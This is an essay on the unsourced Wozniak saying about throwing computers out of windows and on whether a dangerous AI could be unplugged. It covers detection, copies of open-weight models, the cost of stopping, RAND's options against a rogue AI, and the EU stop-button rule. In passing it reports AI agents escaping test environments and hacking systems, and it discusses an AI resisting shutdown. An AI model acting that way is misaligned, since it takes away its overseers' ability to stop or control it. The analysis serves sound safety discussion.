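# "Never trust a computer you can't throw out a window": who said it, and whether a dangerous AI could just be unplugged

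## Where the saying comes from and whether Wozniak said it

"Never trust a computer you can't throw out a window" is a joke about the size of computers. Quotation websites credit it to Steve Wozniak, the engineer who co-founded Apple in 1976 and designed its first two computers, the Apple I and Apple II. People also quote it in discussions of artificial intelligence to make the more serious point that a machine is safe enough as long as someone can reach it and stop it.

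The joke depends on the computer being too big to throw, as nearly every computer was until the mid-1970s. A mainframe is a large, costly computer that an institution owns and many people share. Often its users never touched it. In a 1992 television interview, the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The Machine That Changed The World; Interview with Steve Wozniak*, Wozniak said that he and his friends could write a program for their employer's computer but had to hand it over for other people to run. He remembered pictures of machines that filled rooms, and said that companies like Univac and IBM put dozens of people on a single design. Even a smaller computer, called a minicomputer, cost as much as a house when he was in high school. He told his father that he would live in an apartment and buy a computer instead. At Hewlett-Packard, where he later designed calculators, about 80 engineers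 took turns on one minicomputer.

A personal computer belongs to one person and fits on a desk. The Apple II came in a plastic case small enough to fit through most windows, and its owner connected it to a television and plugged it into the wall. Wozniak thought it was about as powerful as the machine those 80 engineers had shared.

In the broad sense that matters for AI, an off switch is anything people can use to stop a system, from a power cable to a command that ends a program. A home-made computer was very easy to stop. Around 1970, Wozniak and his friend Bill Fernandez built one in a garage from about 20 chips. While the press was there for a story on it, Fernandez stepped on the power supply cable, which sent 35 volts through all the chips and destroyed the computer.

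The unplugging argument applies this picture to AI. It is the claim that advanced AI poses no lasting danger because people can always cut its power or stop it running. An AI model consists mainly of a file of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until they give useful results. To answer a question, a program turns the text into numbers, does a lot of arithmetic on them with the weights, and turns the result back into text. Anyone who has the file can copy it and run it on any suitable machine, and a company with many customers runs many copies at once. Some developers release open-weight models, whose files anyone may download and run. Throwing one computer out of a window may therefore leave every other copy of the model running.

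How much that weakens the unplugging argument depends on several premises, but not on whether Wozniak coined the saying. A famous engineer's name does make the argument somewhat more persuasive, though there is very little evidence for the attribution.

### The oldest copies

The oldest dated copy found so far is from Christmas Eve 2010. bussiere (2010) pasted well over a hundred programmers' jokes and maxims into *citations quote informatic informatique quotes computer science*, a public note on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The note includes the saying in exactly its present wording, with Wozniak's name in brackets underneath but no book, speech or occasion. The saying appears between a *Star Wars* line warning R2-D2 about trusting a strange computer and a definition of hardware as the parts of a computer that people kick.

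GitHub lets the owner of such a note edit it later, so the creation date does not prove that the line was there on the first day. The note's revision history would show whether it was. The joke is probably older than the note, which was plainly compiled from earlier lists. The same quotations appear two or three times in different typography, and there are jokes about Windows XP and the Palm Pilot, a pocket organiser of the late 1990s. Most likely bussiere copied the saying from somewhere that already attributed it to Wozniak.

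No one checked the names in this list, so they are weak evidence of who said what. The advice to write code as if a violent psychopath will have to maintain it appears twice, credited once to Rick Osborne and once to Martin Golding. A quip about theory and practice appears near the top under "Yoggi Berra" and again further down with no name.

Linux Today's *Wise and True Sayings About Computers* does not promise that its attributions are right, and it asks readers to report mistakes. The list is undated, so it cannot show that the saying existed before 2010. It is also weak independent evidence, because it shares at least five jokes with bussiere's note. Both lists also misspell the name of Ken Olsen, the head of Digital Equipment Corporation, as "Olson". A shared mistake can point to a common source, but this one is easy to make independently, so it proves little alone. Together with the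 shared jokes, though, it makes the two lists seem related.

The next dated copy is from 11 August 2013, Wozniak's 63rd birthday, when the Maryland blogger ritalovestowrite (2013) put the saying above a short account of his life in *Steve Wozniak 8.11.13 Thought of the Day*. She credited Biography.com for parts of the biography but gave no source for the quotation. Quotation sites have since added commentary. Past Wisdom's *Never trust a computer you can't throw out a window* turns the saying into advice about not relying too heavily on any one gadget. Such pages show that people like the saying and believe it is Wozniak's, but no number of them can prove that he said it, because they may all derive from one careless list.

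The saying dates from 2010 at the latest, and an earlier example could easily turn up. The 2010 date doesn't account for Usenet, a discussion network older than the web, where users liked to end their messages with a favourite quotation. It also leaves out the "fortune" files from which Unix computers print a random saying, the lists of computer quotations that the website Technologizer ran in 2009, printed books of quotations, and newspaper and magazine archives. Wikiquote's page on Wozniak, the letters on his site, woz.org, or his autobiography *iWoz* (2006) might point to a source. A joke like this could have circulated in any of those places for years before anyone pasted it into GitHub.

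### The computer you can't lift

A very similar line is much better documented. *Macintosh* (2014), a history of the machine, recounts that Steve Jobs presented the Apple Macintosh on 24 January 1984 in the Flint Auditorium at De Anza College. During the presentation, the computer gave a speech through its speech synthesiser. It greeted the audience, said it was glad to be out of its bag, and shared a maxim it had supposedly thought of when it first met an IBM mainframe: "Never trust a computer you can't lift." *Viktor*, a San Francisco Museum of Modern Art page that touches on the history of computer interfaces, quotes the same words and puts the audience at 3,000.

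Steve Hayden wrote that speech, not Jobs or Wozniak. Hayden had been a creative director at Chiat/Day, Apple's advertising agency, and wrote the "1984" commercial for the Macintosh. He confirmed that the speech was his around the launch's 35th anniversary, when he was asked by Ken Segall, an advertising writer whom he had given his start on the Apple account. Segall recounts his answer in *The first Mac’s speechwriter, unmasked!*. Hayden said that Susan Kare, who worked on the Macintosh, had phoned him in a panic because she needed something within about half an hour to prove that the machine could talk. He faxed the text from Los Angeles, and she called back at once to say that they loved it and wanted no changes. Hayden thought the jokes were "pure cornball" and believed that they worked only because a talking computer was such a novelty.

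This account is one man's memory, told to a friend 35 years later. But it includes details that another person could contradict, his job was writing lines like this one (he later ran IBM's advertising), and he makes little of the achievement. There seems to be no good reason to doubt him.

The window joke may have grown out of Hayden's line. The first six words are identical, and the point is the same: a computer deserves suspicion if it is too big for a person to handle. Both lines are also linked to Apple. Hayden's line carried no writer's name, because the machine delivered it in the first person, and jokes without a known author tend to acquire one. Even Segall, who knew Apple's advertising from the inside, began by asking whether Jobs had written the speech. Someone who half remembered an Apple joke about big computers might well have credited it to an Apple founder, and perhaps changed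 lifting to throwing.

No document found so far shows that this happened. No copy quotes the Macintosh as mentioning a window, and none credits Wozniak with the version about lifting. A misattributed line from the launch would also more likely have been credited to Jobs, who was the founder on stage that day and the more famous of the two. Jobs even talked in similar terms. In an interview with WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, he spoke of being able to get his arms around a computer, and admitted that they had not quite fitted around the first desktop machine he saw. If the joke came to be credited to Wozniak instead, the most likely reason is that he was the engineer of the pair and was known for pranks.

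Two people could also have come up with the joke separately. "Never trust a..." is an old formula that people keep adapting, and bussiere's collection has another example, about programmers in suits, with no author. Wanting to throw a computer out of the window is also common. Or Hayden, with half an hour to fill a speech, could have borrowed from the window joke, if engineers were already telling it before 1984. The dates known at present make that look unlikely, but they are too sparse to rule it out.

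Where the wording came from and whether Wozniak ever said it are separate questions. He could have heard the Macintosh's joke, as many people at Apple must have, and improved on it at a party. The quotation pages would then be right that he said it, but Hayden would still deserve half the credit.

### What Wozniak is on record as saying

In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting recording, Wozniak talks about large computers and the people who had to put up with them, so it is one of the best places to look for the saying. The recording is unedited and runs for an hour and three quarters, but the saying isn't in it.

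One exchange in the interview makes that absence slightly more significant. The interviewer asked what Wozniak had achieved with the Apple II. He replied that people had once been servants of the computer, which was worth much more than they were, and that the computer now did their bidding. She wanted a cleaner version, and he went through the same thought five or six times before arriving at "Now the computers are obedient servants to us." She was pressing him, in a friendly way, for one snappy sentence about big computers and small ones, so a well-worn joke on the subject would have fit. But people do forget their best lines in front of a camera, so its absence is only slight evidence against his having said it.

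The saying is close to what Wozniak thought about computers. His complaint about large ones was about power. Companies owned them, specialists guarded them, and everyone else had to adapt to the machine. He wanted his own computer so badly that he and a friend who had a key used to enter a community college at midnight, run punched cards through its IBM computer for two hours, and sneak out. He showed his first designs to the Homebrew Computer Club, a group of hobbyists who hoped, in his words, to make computing "serve people and not be a master of the people."

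The saying suits Wozniak, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because people wouldn't repeat a false attribution unless it suited him too.

Seven years later, on 31 December 1999, a high-school student emailed Wozniak a list of questions that asked directly for his favourite quotation. Cone (2011) published the answers in *Steve Wozniak Interview*. Wozniak chose "A family of five deserves five votes" and added that the line was his own. He meant that schools lose out on public money because children cannot vote. In California, he said, a property tax increase for schools needed two thirds of the vote when only a third of families had children in school. The reply shows that he was happy to quote himself and claim a line as his, but he could have coined other, funnier lines that were not his favourite.

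In the same exchange, Wozniak complained that programs had grown so complicated, and worked so badly with each new operating system, that students were becoming "slaves to the technology". He wrote that it had been the other way round for a while when Apple began. This complaint fits a bit awkwardly with the joke. In his 1992 story, the computers that had power over people were huge machines that belonged to companies, but by 1999 they were ordinary school computers, small enough to throw out a window. He was still complaining about technology in December 2010. According to a news report reposted by the blog Jewish Preppers (2010), he told an audience that he had spent countless hours trying to fix a media player, and joked that everything with a computer in it was going to fail and that the solution was to kill the inventors.

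None of this contradicts the saying, which is only a warning about computers too big to throw. But it does suggest that size was no longer Wozniak's main complaint. If the joke is his, it fits the 1970s or 1980s better than the years when the known copies appear.

Wozniak's sense of humour makes the attribution more plausible. Shortly before Apple, he ran Dial-a-Joke, a phone line that played recorded jokes, and he called it the first service of its kind in the San Francisco Bay Area. He also wrote a program that dumped 14 pages of jokes into the Homebrew club's online chat, and kept quiet while the other members complained. He could certainly have come up with the line about the window, but he could just as well have repeated somebody else's, and a listener could then have credited it to him.

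### Plausible but unsourced

This evidence neither confirms nor refutes the attribution to Wozniak. It is plausible because the joke suits his humour and views, and every copy found so far that names a speaker names him. Such lists often mix up their authors, so that agreement is some evidence, but not much if the lists copied each other. None of those copies gives an occasion, and the oldest dates from more than thirty years after the Apple II, so the attribution remains unsourced. Calling the saying misattributed would take evidence for another author, and Hayden is the documented author only of the version about lifting. The window version is best credited simply as "attributed to Steve Wozniak".

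A recording, a letter or a passage in something he published would confirm that Wozniak said it, as would a report from the time by someone who heard him say it and noted where. The most promising texts are the long interviews from his Apple years and the decade after: Williams and Moore (1984), *The Apple Story, Part 2*, in *BYTE*; Goodman (1984), *Apple Computer*, in *Creative Computing*; and Mark (1998), *An Interview with Steve Wozniak*. In all three he was talking about his work with people who would have enjoyed the joke and printed it.

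An older copy of the saying with another name or no name would shift the verdict towards misattribution, especially if it dated from after 1984 and quoted the Macintosh's line with the verb changed. A copy from before 1984 would show that the joke did not come from Hayden's speech, but it would leave Wozniak's claim about as strong as it is now unless it carried his name.

Someone could also ask Wozniak. A denial would be strong evidence, but a yes would be weaker, because after seeing the line under his name for well over a decade he may sincerely come to remember saying it. He has been easy to reach in the past, and answered Cone in about two hours on New Year's Eve.

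## How a joke about computers became a remark about AI

The saying appears mostly in lists of computer jokes that look much alike. Freise, in *OT Computer Philosophy*, posted eight quotations to a forum for users of a 3D graphics program. Wozniak's line about the window comes just after Mitch Ratcliffe's joke that a computer lets people make mistakes faster than any other invention except perhaps handguns and tequila. Both jokes also appear in the Data Governance Institute's *Technology Quotes* and in Linux Today's list. Neither Freise nor the Data Governance Institute gives a date or an occasion for Wozniak's line. The institute's compiler dated another quotation, a publisher's 1957 forecast that data processing was a fad, so the compiler presumably didn't know the date of Wozniak's.

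Lists devoted to Wozniak are no better. *Steve Wozniak*, a page on the education website Kids on the Yard, has thirteen quotations, though its heading gives the number as two, and one of the thirteen is a longer version of another. According to a disclaimer, quotations reflect their authors' views at the time they spoke or wrote, but the page gives no dates, so readers can't tell when that was.

More pages like these do not strengthen the attribution, because a compiler who copies an older list also copies its names, including any mistakes. The wording of Ratcliffe's joke varies between lists (the Data Governance Institute has the tequila before the handguns), so the compilers may have used different sources, but those sources could still go back to one mistake. A page would count as separate evidence only if its compiler had found the line somewhere other than a list, such as in a speech,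 and said where.

### Three things the joke could mean

One reading is that people should have computers small enough for one person to own and master. Kids on the Yard's page supports this reading, but only through the other quotations near the saying. In one of them, Wozniak remembers his computer club expecting that computers would belong to everyone and "free us from the people who owned computers". This reading also best fits what he said about mainframes in 1992.

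In another reading, throwing the computer out the window stands for managing without it. Past Wisdom's explanation of the saying describes a coffee shop owner whose electronic till crashes. If the till holds the only record of sales and stock, the shop is stuck, but with a paper ledger and a cash box it can stay open.

The joke can also mean that people should keep the physical power to destroy a machine that misbehaves. The Data Governance Institute's page comes closest to this reading, because its introduction describes being so frustrated by a lost email or a jammed copier that you want to set the device on fire and toss it out of the window. Freise doesn't explain the joke, and his list fits any of these readings.

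The joke can be read as being about whether people can destroy a computer or whether they can do without it. Anyone can throw a phone out of a window, but many people would struggle to get through a week without one. A mainframe that an office hardly uses is impossible to throw but easy to do without. Only the first reading bears on the unplugging argument, because it concerns whether people could stop an AI.

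### The saying in writing about AI

A few searches have so far turned up only one article that applies the saying to AI, so the connection seems uncommon, however popular the quotation is by itself. The searches could easily have missed talks, podcasts and social media posts, but if this were a standard line in debates about AI safety, more examples should have been easy to find.

On 24 March 2015, the computer security company Sophos published a blog post about whether AI would keep humans as pets (Sophos, 2015). The writer thought that some outcomes are so bad that it matters only whether they are possible, so listing obstacles that might prevent them missed the point. He thought such obstacles were easy to name. For example, computers had improved largely because engineers kept making transistors smaller, and that might continue for only a few more years. He ended the post with the saying,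 credited to Wozniak.

The one article that connects the saying with AI uses it as a warning. The emphasis is on "never trust", and the computer nobody can throw is presumably an AI that might escape human control. In the unplugging argument, the emphasis is on the window, because people who can throw the computer out have little to fear. Both readings fit the joke, which gives a condition for trusting a computer but leaves open which computers meet it.

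In a comment under the same post, a reader named Chuck made the unplugging argument. He suggested "just pulling the plug if things get out of hand", because no machine can run without power. Paul Ducklin replied with a line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer, HAL, politely refuses an astronaut's order. Chuck did not mention the saying, and the article's writer did not recommend pulling the plug.

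### Turning off the power

The idea of controlling a thinking machine through its power supply is almost as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, raised it on BBC radio on 15 May 1951. His talk, *Can digital computers think?* (1951), was one of five by British computer pioneers on the Third Programme, a service for serious music and lectures. The BBC repeated the talk on 3 July. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reports that no sound recording survives. A BBC transcript does, and King's College, Cambridge, has Turing's typescript with handwritten notes.

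*Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes the passage at length. Turing asked where people would stand if a machine came to think more intelligently than they did. He said that even if they could keep machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they should as a species "feel greatly humbled". He compared this with the possibility that the pig or the rat might overtake humanity, which he said people had stopped worrying about because they had lived with these animals for so long without them getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer and could reasonably make people anxious. If it came at all, he said, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

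Turing wrote "even if", so he was only supposing that cutting the power might work. He pointed out that people would still have to live with machines cleverer than themselves. He didn't say whether cutting the power would work, so his remark is weak support for either side of the present argument.

*Mocking AI Panic*, an essay on old fears about intelligent machines, makes Turing's remark more comforting by leaving out both "even if" and the part about being humbled. It presents the remark as a joke with some common sense in it. Gonçalves agrees that Turing was being ironic but thinks he was seriously targeting chauvinists of every sort, above all intellectuals who might give up thinking independently to keep their power. Another of Turing's talks from about 1951 supports taking him seriously. In the passage that Gonçalves quotes from it, which doesn't mention the power supply, Turing said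 that machines would not die, that they would sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

Barack Obama's version was more plainly a joke. While he was US president, he guest-edited the November 2016 issue of *WIRED* and chose to discuss AI with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. Their conversation was published online on 12 October, according to MIT News. Ito said that AI with general abilities would first need several breakthroughs, which people could watch for. Obama replied, laughing, that somebody just had to stay close to the power cord and yank it out when they saw it about to happen. Taken literally, his plan requires someone to recognise the moment and the AI to depend on a single cord. The quip sums up the intuition well, though it would be unfair to treat it as his policy.

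The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson used to say, more seriously, that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI, but he later said he had changed his mind. Both remarks are hard to date. The American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, a panel on AI that he chaired, is a promising place to look for them. He has also dismissed the danger without arguing that AI could be unplugged. At a conference called Rev 4, according to InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt*, he accepted that AI needed some checks and balances but rejected the idea of machine overlords dominating the world.

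The clearest recent example is a reader's comment on The Bulwark, a political news site, apparently from late 2025. The reader argued that today's AI does not think, and that if engineers ever built something that did, "all that is necessary" would be to disconnect it from the network. This differs slightly from cutting the power, since an isolated machine can keep running. The same reader praised HAL as a realistic depiction of AI. HAL is an awkward choice for this argument because, in the film, an astronaut disconnects it only after it has killed the rest of the crew.

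One anonymous comment is weak evidence of what people in general believe, and no comparable statement from 2026 has turned up. Still, in these examples only ordinary readers make the argument without hedging. Turing put it in a conditional, Obama was joking, and Tyson withdrew it. The argument could be right, but none of the three set out a case for it, so its best case has to be put together from its premises.

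### Wozniak's own views on AI

Wozniak's opinions on AI have changed several times. According to the Future of Life Institute (2015), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, he had long dismissed the idea that machines might overtake people within decades, but recent progress had made him consider it. In March 2015 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that computers would take over from humans, "no question". In a passage that Sophos quoted, he said that machines built to take care of everything would think faster than people and would "get rid of the slow humans" to run companies more efficiently. He had started to imagine life as a pet, so he planned to treat his own dog really nicely. ITPro's *Wozniak* reports that he said researchers should not aim to build machines that take care of everything, because that kind of automation would destroy human creativity.

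In May, MacDailyNews (2015) ran a headline based on his remark that people had made machines too important, turning humans into the family pet. A reader who had attended the event disputed the context, so the headline may not fairly represent the remark. If it does, his worry was closer to Past Wisdom's coffee shop than to a machine that needs destroying.

In late June, Wozniak told an audience that he had "got over" his fear of computers replacing people, Fortune (2015) reported. He said machines would not be able to do that for hundreds of years, and by then they would be smart enough to know that they had to preserve nature, including humans. They would also help people because people were the "gods originally". His reassurance relied on the machines' good judgment rather than on people's ability to switch them off or, as in the joke, throw them out a window. At the same event, he warned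 that connected devices in the home could attack people.

Wozniak came closest to the unplugging argument in February 2023, on the television channel CNBC. MacDailyNews' *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes him as saying that he had once been convinced computers would have feelings and be like humans, but had changed his mind. AI would only do things that helped people, he said, and "we would still be in control", because a machine would not sit there wondering what to do today. He meant that machines would have no plans of their own, and he did not mention cutting the power.

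That spring he signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter is more consistent with his February remarks than it may seem, because he was now worried about how other people would use AI. Pringle (2023), in *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak isn't scared of A.I*, reported that he wanted AI slowed down and expected "horrible people" to use it for "evil things". A few days later Taylor (2023), in *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak says a human needs to be held responsible*, reported that he proposed holding a person responsible for whatever an AI creates, to stop "bad actors" from tricking the public. Being able to unplug an AI does little to prevent this kind of misuse, because a fraudster using it would not want to turn it off.

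In October 2025, Steve Wozniak joined more than 850 people in signing a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at virtually all mental tasks. MacDailyNews' *Hundreds of public figures, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak* (2025) also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern AI, as signatories. According to 9to5Mac's text of the statement, they called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done "safely and controllably". Someone confident that a superintelligence could be switched off later would have had less reason to sign.

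Wozniak's remarks in 2026 were more about disappointment than danger. *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak admits he's 'disappointed a lot' by AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that in March, around Apple's 50th anniversary, he said AI had "disappointed" him a lot and that he hardly used it. He found its writing too dry and too perfect. Tom's Guide's *'I am not a fan of AI'* quotes his complaint that "you become dependent on it", and his wish to know that a human being who understood emotions was doing the thinking. He told CNN that he had seen no sign of AI replacing people. In an interview for Pictet's *Technology legend Steve Wozniak surveys the IT landscape*, he accepted the word "artificial" but not "intelligence". Mantella (2026), who was sitting on the stage when he spoke to graduates at Grand Valley State University in Michigan, writes in *Graduates cheered Steve Wozniak's affirmation of humans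 over AI. Leaders, pay attention* that the arena roared when he told them they all had AI, "actual intelligence".

A person can, without contradiction, think little of today's AI and still want a ban on something much stronger. But Wozniak does not offer unplugging as the answer to a dangerous AI in any of these interviews or statements. Even if the joke about the window is his, there is no sign that he meant it as advice about AI.

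## Whether people could find, reach and afford to switch off a dangerous AI

The unplugging argument usually takes one sentence, but it depends on four separate claims:

1. People notice that an AI is dangerous while they still have time to act.
2. They can reach every machine that is running it.
3. Whoever holds the off switch is willing to bear the cost of using it.
4. The AI does not prevent them.

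The argument requires all four claims to be true, so it can be much weaker than any one of them. If each claim had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only about 66%. The 90% figure is invented, and the claims aren't really independent, since people who notice a problem early have fewer machines to reach and less to lose by stopping them. But someone who finds each claim fairly plausible should still be less sure of the conclusion than of any single claim.

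Whether an AI would prevent people from stopping it depends on how AI systems behave, which researchers study through theory and experiments. The other three claims depend mostly on people, buildings and money, and they can be false even if the AI never resists.

Whether people could find, reach and afford to switch off an AI depends greatly on the system. A chatbot might run on one office computer, a company might run a model in its data centres for millions of customers, or people might have downloaded an open-weight model thousands of times. The saying about the window and Obama's joke about staying close to the power cord both fit the office computer, which few people worry about.

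### Noticing the danger

A switch helps only someone who knows when to use it. Norbert Wiener (1960) made this objection in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He thought people should entirely reject the common assumption that they could interfere with a machine at any time because people had built it.

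If a machine handles information faster than people can follow, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease of the nervous system. A patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he can't stand up because he gets no signals about the position of his body. Someone who has a working off switch but no idea what the machine is doing is in much the same situation.

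Another of his examples shows that speed is only part of the problem. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and it fills his warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy. The factory is neither fast nor clever, and the owner could stop it at any time, but he may be bankrupt by the time he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

Wiener had some evidence that people were already failing to keep track of what their machines were doing. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, programs that learned checkers could beat their programmers with tactics the programmers had not foreseen. But he didn't think disaster was inevitable. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he agreed that computers might get the upper hand but called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness", which people can presumably correct.

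The best reply to Wiener is that AI developers can learn when to stop before a disaster happens. They can test a model before anyone depends on it, release it to a few users first, and monitor what it does. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The tests gave OpenAI the information that the bottle manufacturer lacked, while stopping was still easy.

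The GPT-6.1 Astra case shows that people can notice a problem in time, but it is little evidence of how often they will. It is only one success, and a danger that the tests missed would not have made the news. Testing also works best on dangers that someone has thought to test for.

Even after an AI has started causing harm, people may not know that an AI is responsible, and so may not know to switch it off. The American research institute RAND ran an exercise, described in *Infinite Potential*, in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. The organisers told them only in the second turn, about one week into the game, that uncontrolled AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were responsible. The organisers chose that delay, so it doesn't show how long a real investigation would take. But a key lesson of the exercise was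 that governments would need to establish who or what was behind an attack before they could agree on a response.

Dangerous behaviour is easiest to notice in an office where one person reads everything the chatbot writes. A company that runs a model in its own data centres can also monitor it, but with millions of customers it has to leave most of the monitoring to other programs. The developer of an open-weight model sees almost nothing of what it does, because other people run it on their own machines. If one of those copies starts doing harm, its victims will probably be the first to find out.

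### Reaching every machine

The hardware AI needs supports the argument that it could be unplugged. The largest models run on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which need cooling equipment and enormous amounts of electricity from the grid. Such buildings are hard to hide, and their operators can stop a model with a command. Running a model in several data centres at once adds little difficulty if one company controls them all. In this respect, a giant model that only its developer holds may be nearly as easy to stop as the office chatbot.

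An AI that escaped from such a place would also lose a lot of computing power. Vermeer (2025) points out in a RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, that it might have to gather computing power from scattered, defended devices, while the people trying to stop it could use whole data centres.

But weights are easy to copy, and a company can't recall a stolen copy of its model, much as it can't recall an open-weight model after release. Anthropic and OpenAI have also both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December 2026.

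Open-weight models can spread without being stolen or escaping. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, describes how people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products that don't disclose where it came from. The committees compared this with Chinese telecoms equipment, which stays on the tower where it was installed.

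The companies the committees investigated show how hard it would be even to list a model's copies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. The delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither had paid the developers or signed an agreement with them, so there are no sales records to consult. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which became public only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model. These are large, well-known businesses that answered the committees' questions. IANS also mentions a Chinese military project that called for models from four developers to run on a network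 with no internet connection, where no outsider could send a stop command.

The number of copies makes the problem look worse than it is. A copy on a disk does nothing until someone runs it, and most running copies do dull work, such as summarising customer support calls. If one agent is causing trouble because of the task someone gave it, people need to stop only that agent. They need to reach every copy only if all of them would be dangerous, or if someone is likely to start another after they stop the first.

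The second possibility is more realistic at present. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer reported in September 2026 that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had judged it too dangerous for general release. The committee added that anyone could remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. People noticed the danger from both models, but only Mythos Preview's owner could still restrict access to it.

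Vermeer considered three things that the United States might be able to do, alone and at short notice, if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world, and found none of them reliable.

The most drastic option is to set off nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse burns out electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the strength of the pulse to a tenth, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The pulse would probably do more damage to the power grid, which people would need in order to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack on them.

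The internet has no central switch. One way to shut it down is to disable the 13 root servers at the top of the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the United States, so this may be feasible. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Another way is to have the biggest network companies withdraw the routes that carry traffic between them, but most of those companies are probably outside the United States. Physically disconnecting everything would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and many private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete its copies, and would have to organise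 the search without the internet.

The last option is to release other AI programs to compete with the rogue one for computing power, or to find and delete it. Vermeer thought this more likely to work than the other options but highly speculative, and people might lose control of these programs too. He concluded that governments should coordinate their plans before any crisis and, above all, prevent one.

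This seriously weakens the idea that somebody could always switch everything off, but Vermeer was studying what could be done after ordinary unplugging had failed. He left out cutting the power to individual data centres because he was looking for options with worldwide reach. He wrote that cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than a nuclear pulse where the authorities know which sites to target. He also assumed that the AI could survive without people to maintain it, which is a strong assumption because chips fail and power stations need staff.

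### Bearing the cost

People sometimes accept enormous costs to stop a dangerous technology. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a crash, although airlines had hundreds of the aircraft in service. But that crash was the model's second in five months, and the aircraft had kept flying after the first. If an AI were clearly about to kill people, its owner would probably switch it off despite the lost revenue, but the danger might not be clear at first.

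Switching off an AI can be difficult even when very little is at stake. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from its chatbot ChatGPT. Many users were upset, some because they had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

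OpenAI was replacing a product, not responding to an emergency, so this doesn't show that it would give way to protests about switching off a dangerous model. Still, users' objections kept GPT-4o available without the model itself having to resist being switched off. OpenAI did retire it six months after first deciding to, but by then hardly anyone was using it.

For businesses, the cost is more practical. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees, published their findings on Chinese open-weight models (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). They warned that removing such models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026).

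The references to years and billions of dollars come from an earlier case. In 2012, a House committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American phone networks. Carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen feared that AI would follow the same pattern. For AI models themselves, the House Homeland Security Committee gives a shorter time, saying that replacing them "can take months of work".

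The only company estimate that IANS reports is from DoorDash, which thought it would need six months to replace one model that was part of a larger system, but could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. This estimate is more favorable to the unplugging argument than the headline about years.

Replacing a model also takes much longer than stopping it. DoorDash could presumably shut down even the deeply embedded model in an afternoon. It would need the six months to get the same work done some other way, and the harm from stopping is whatever goes wrong in the meantime. At Airbnb, Chinese models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. Losing them overnight would mean slow replies and some angry customers, which Airbnb could survive. A hospital or an electricity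 network that relied on AI as heavily would have a much harder choice.

All of this assumes that whoever holds the switch wants to avoid harm. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, using a hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The person best placed to switch off that copy was the attacker. For open-weight models, this is the weakest point of the unplugging argument, because the people who would have to switch off a copy are sometimes the ones who want it running, even if stopping it may cause little loss.

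### The "stop" button in European law

Laws can at least require a switch. Under the European Union's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that supply a high-risk AI system must enable the people overseeing it to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters because stopping a machine halfway through a job can be more dangerous than letting it finish.

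The same article also addresses Wiener's objection by requiring that overseers be able to monitor the system, detect anomalies and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. But suppliers have to provide all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", which is open to interpretation.

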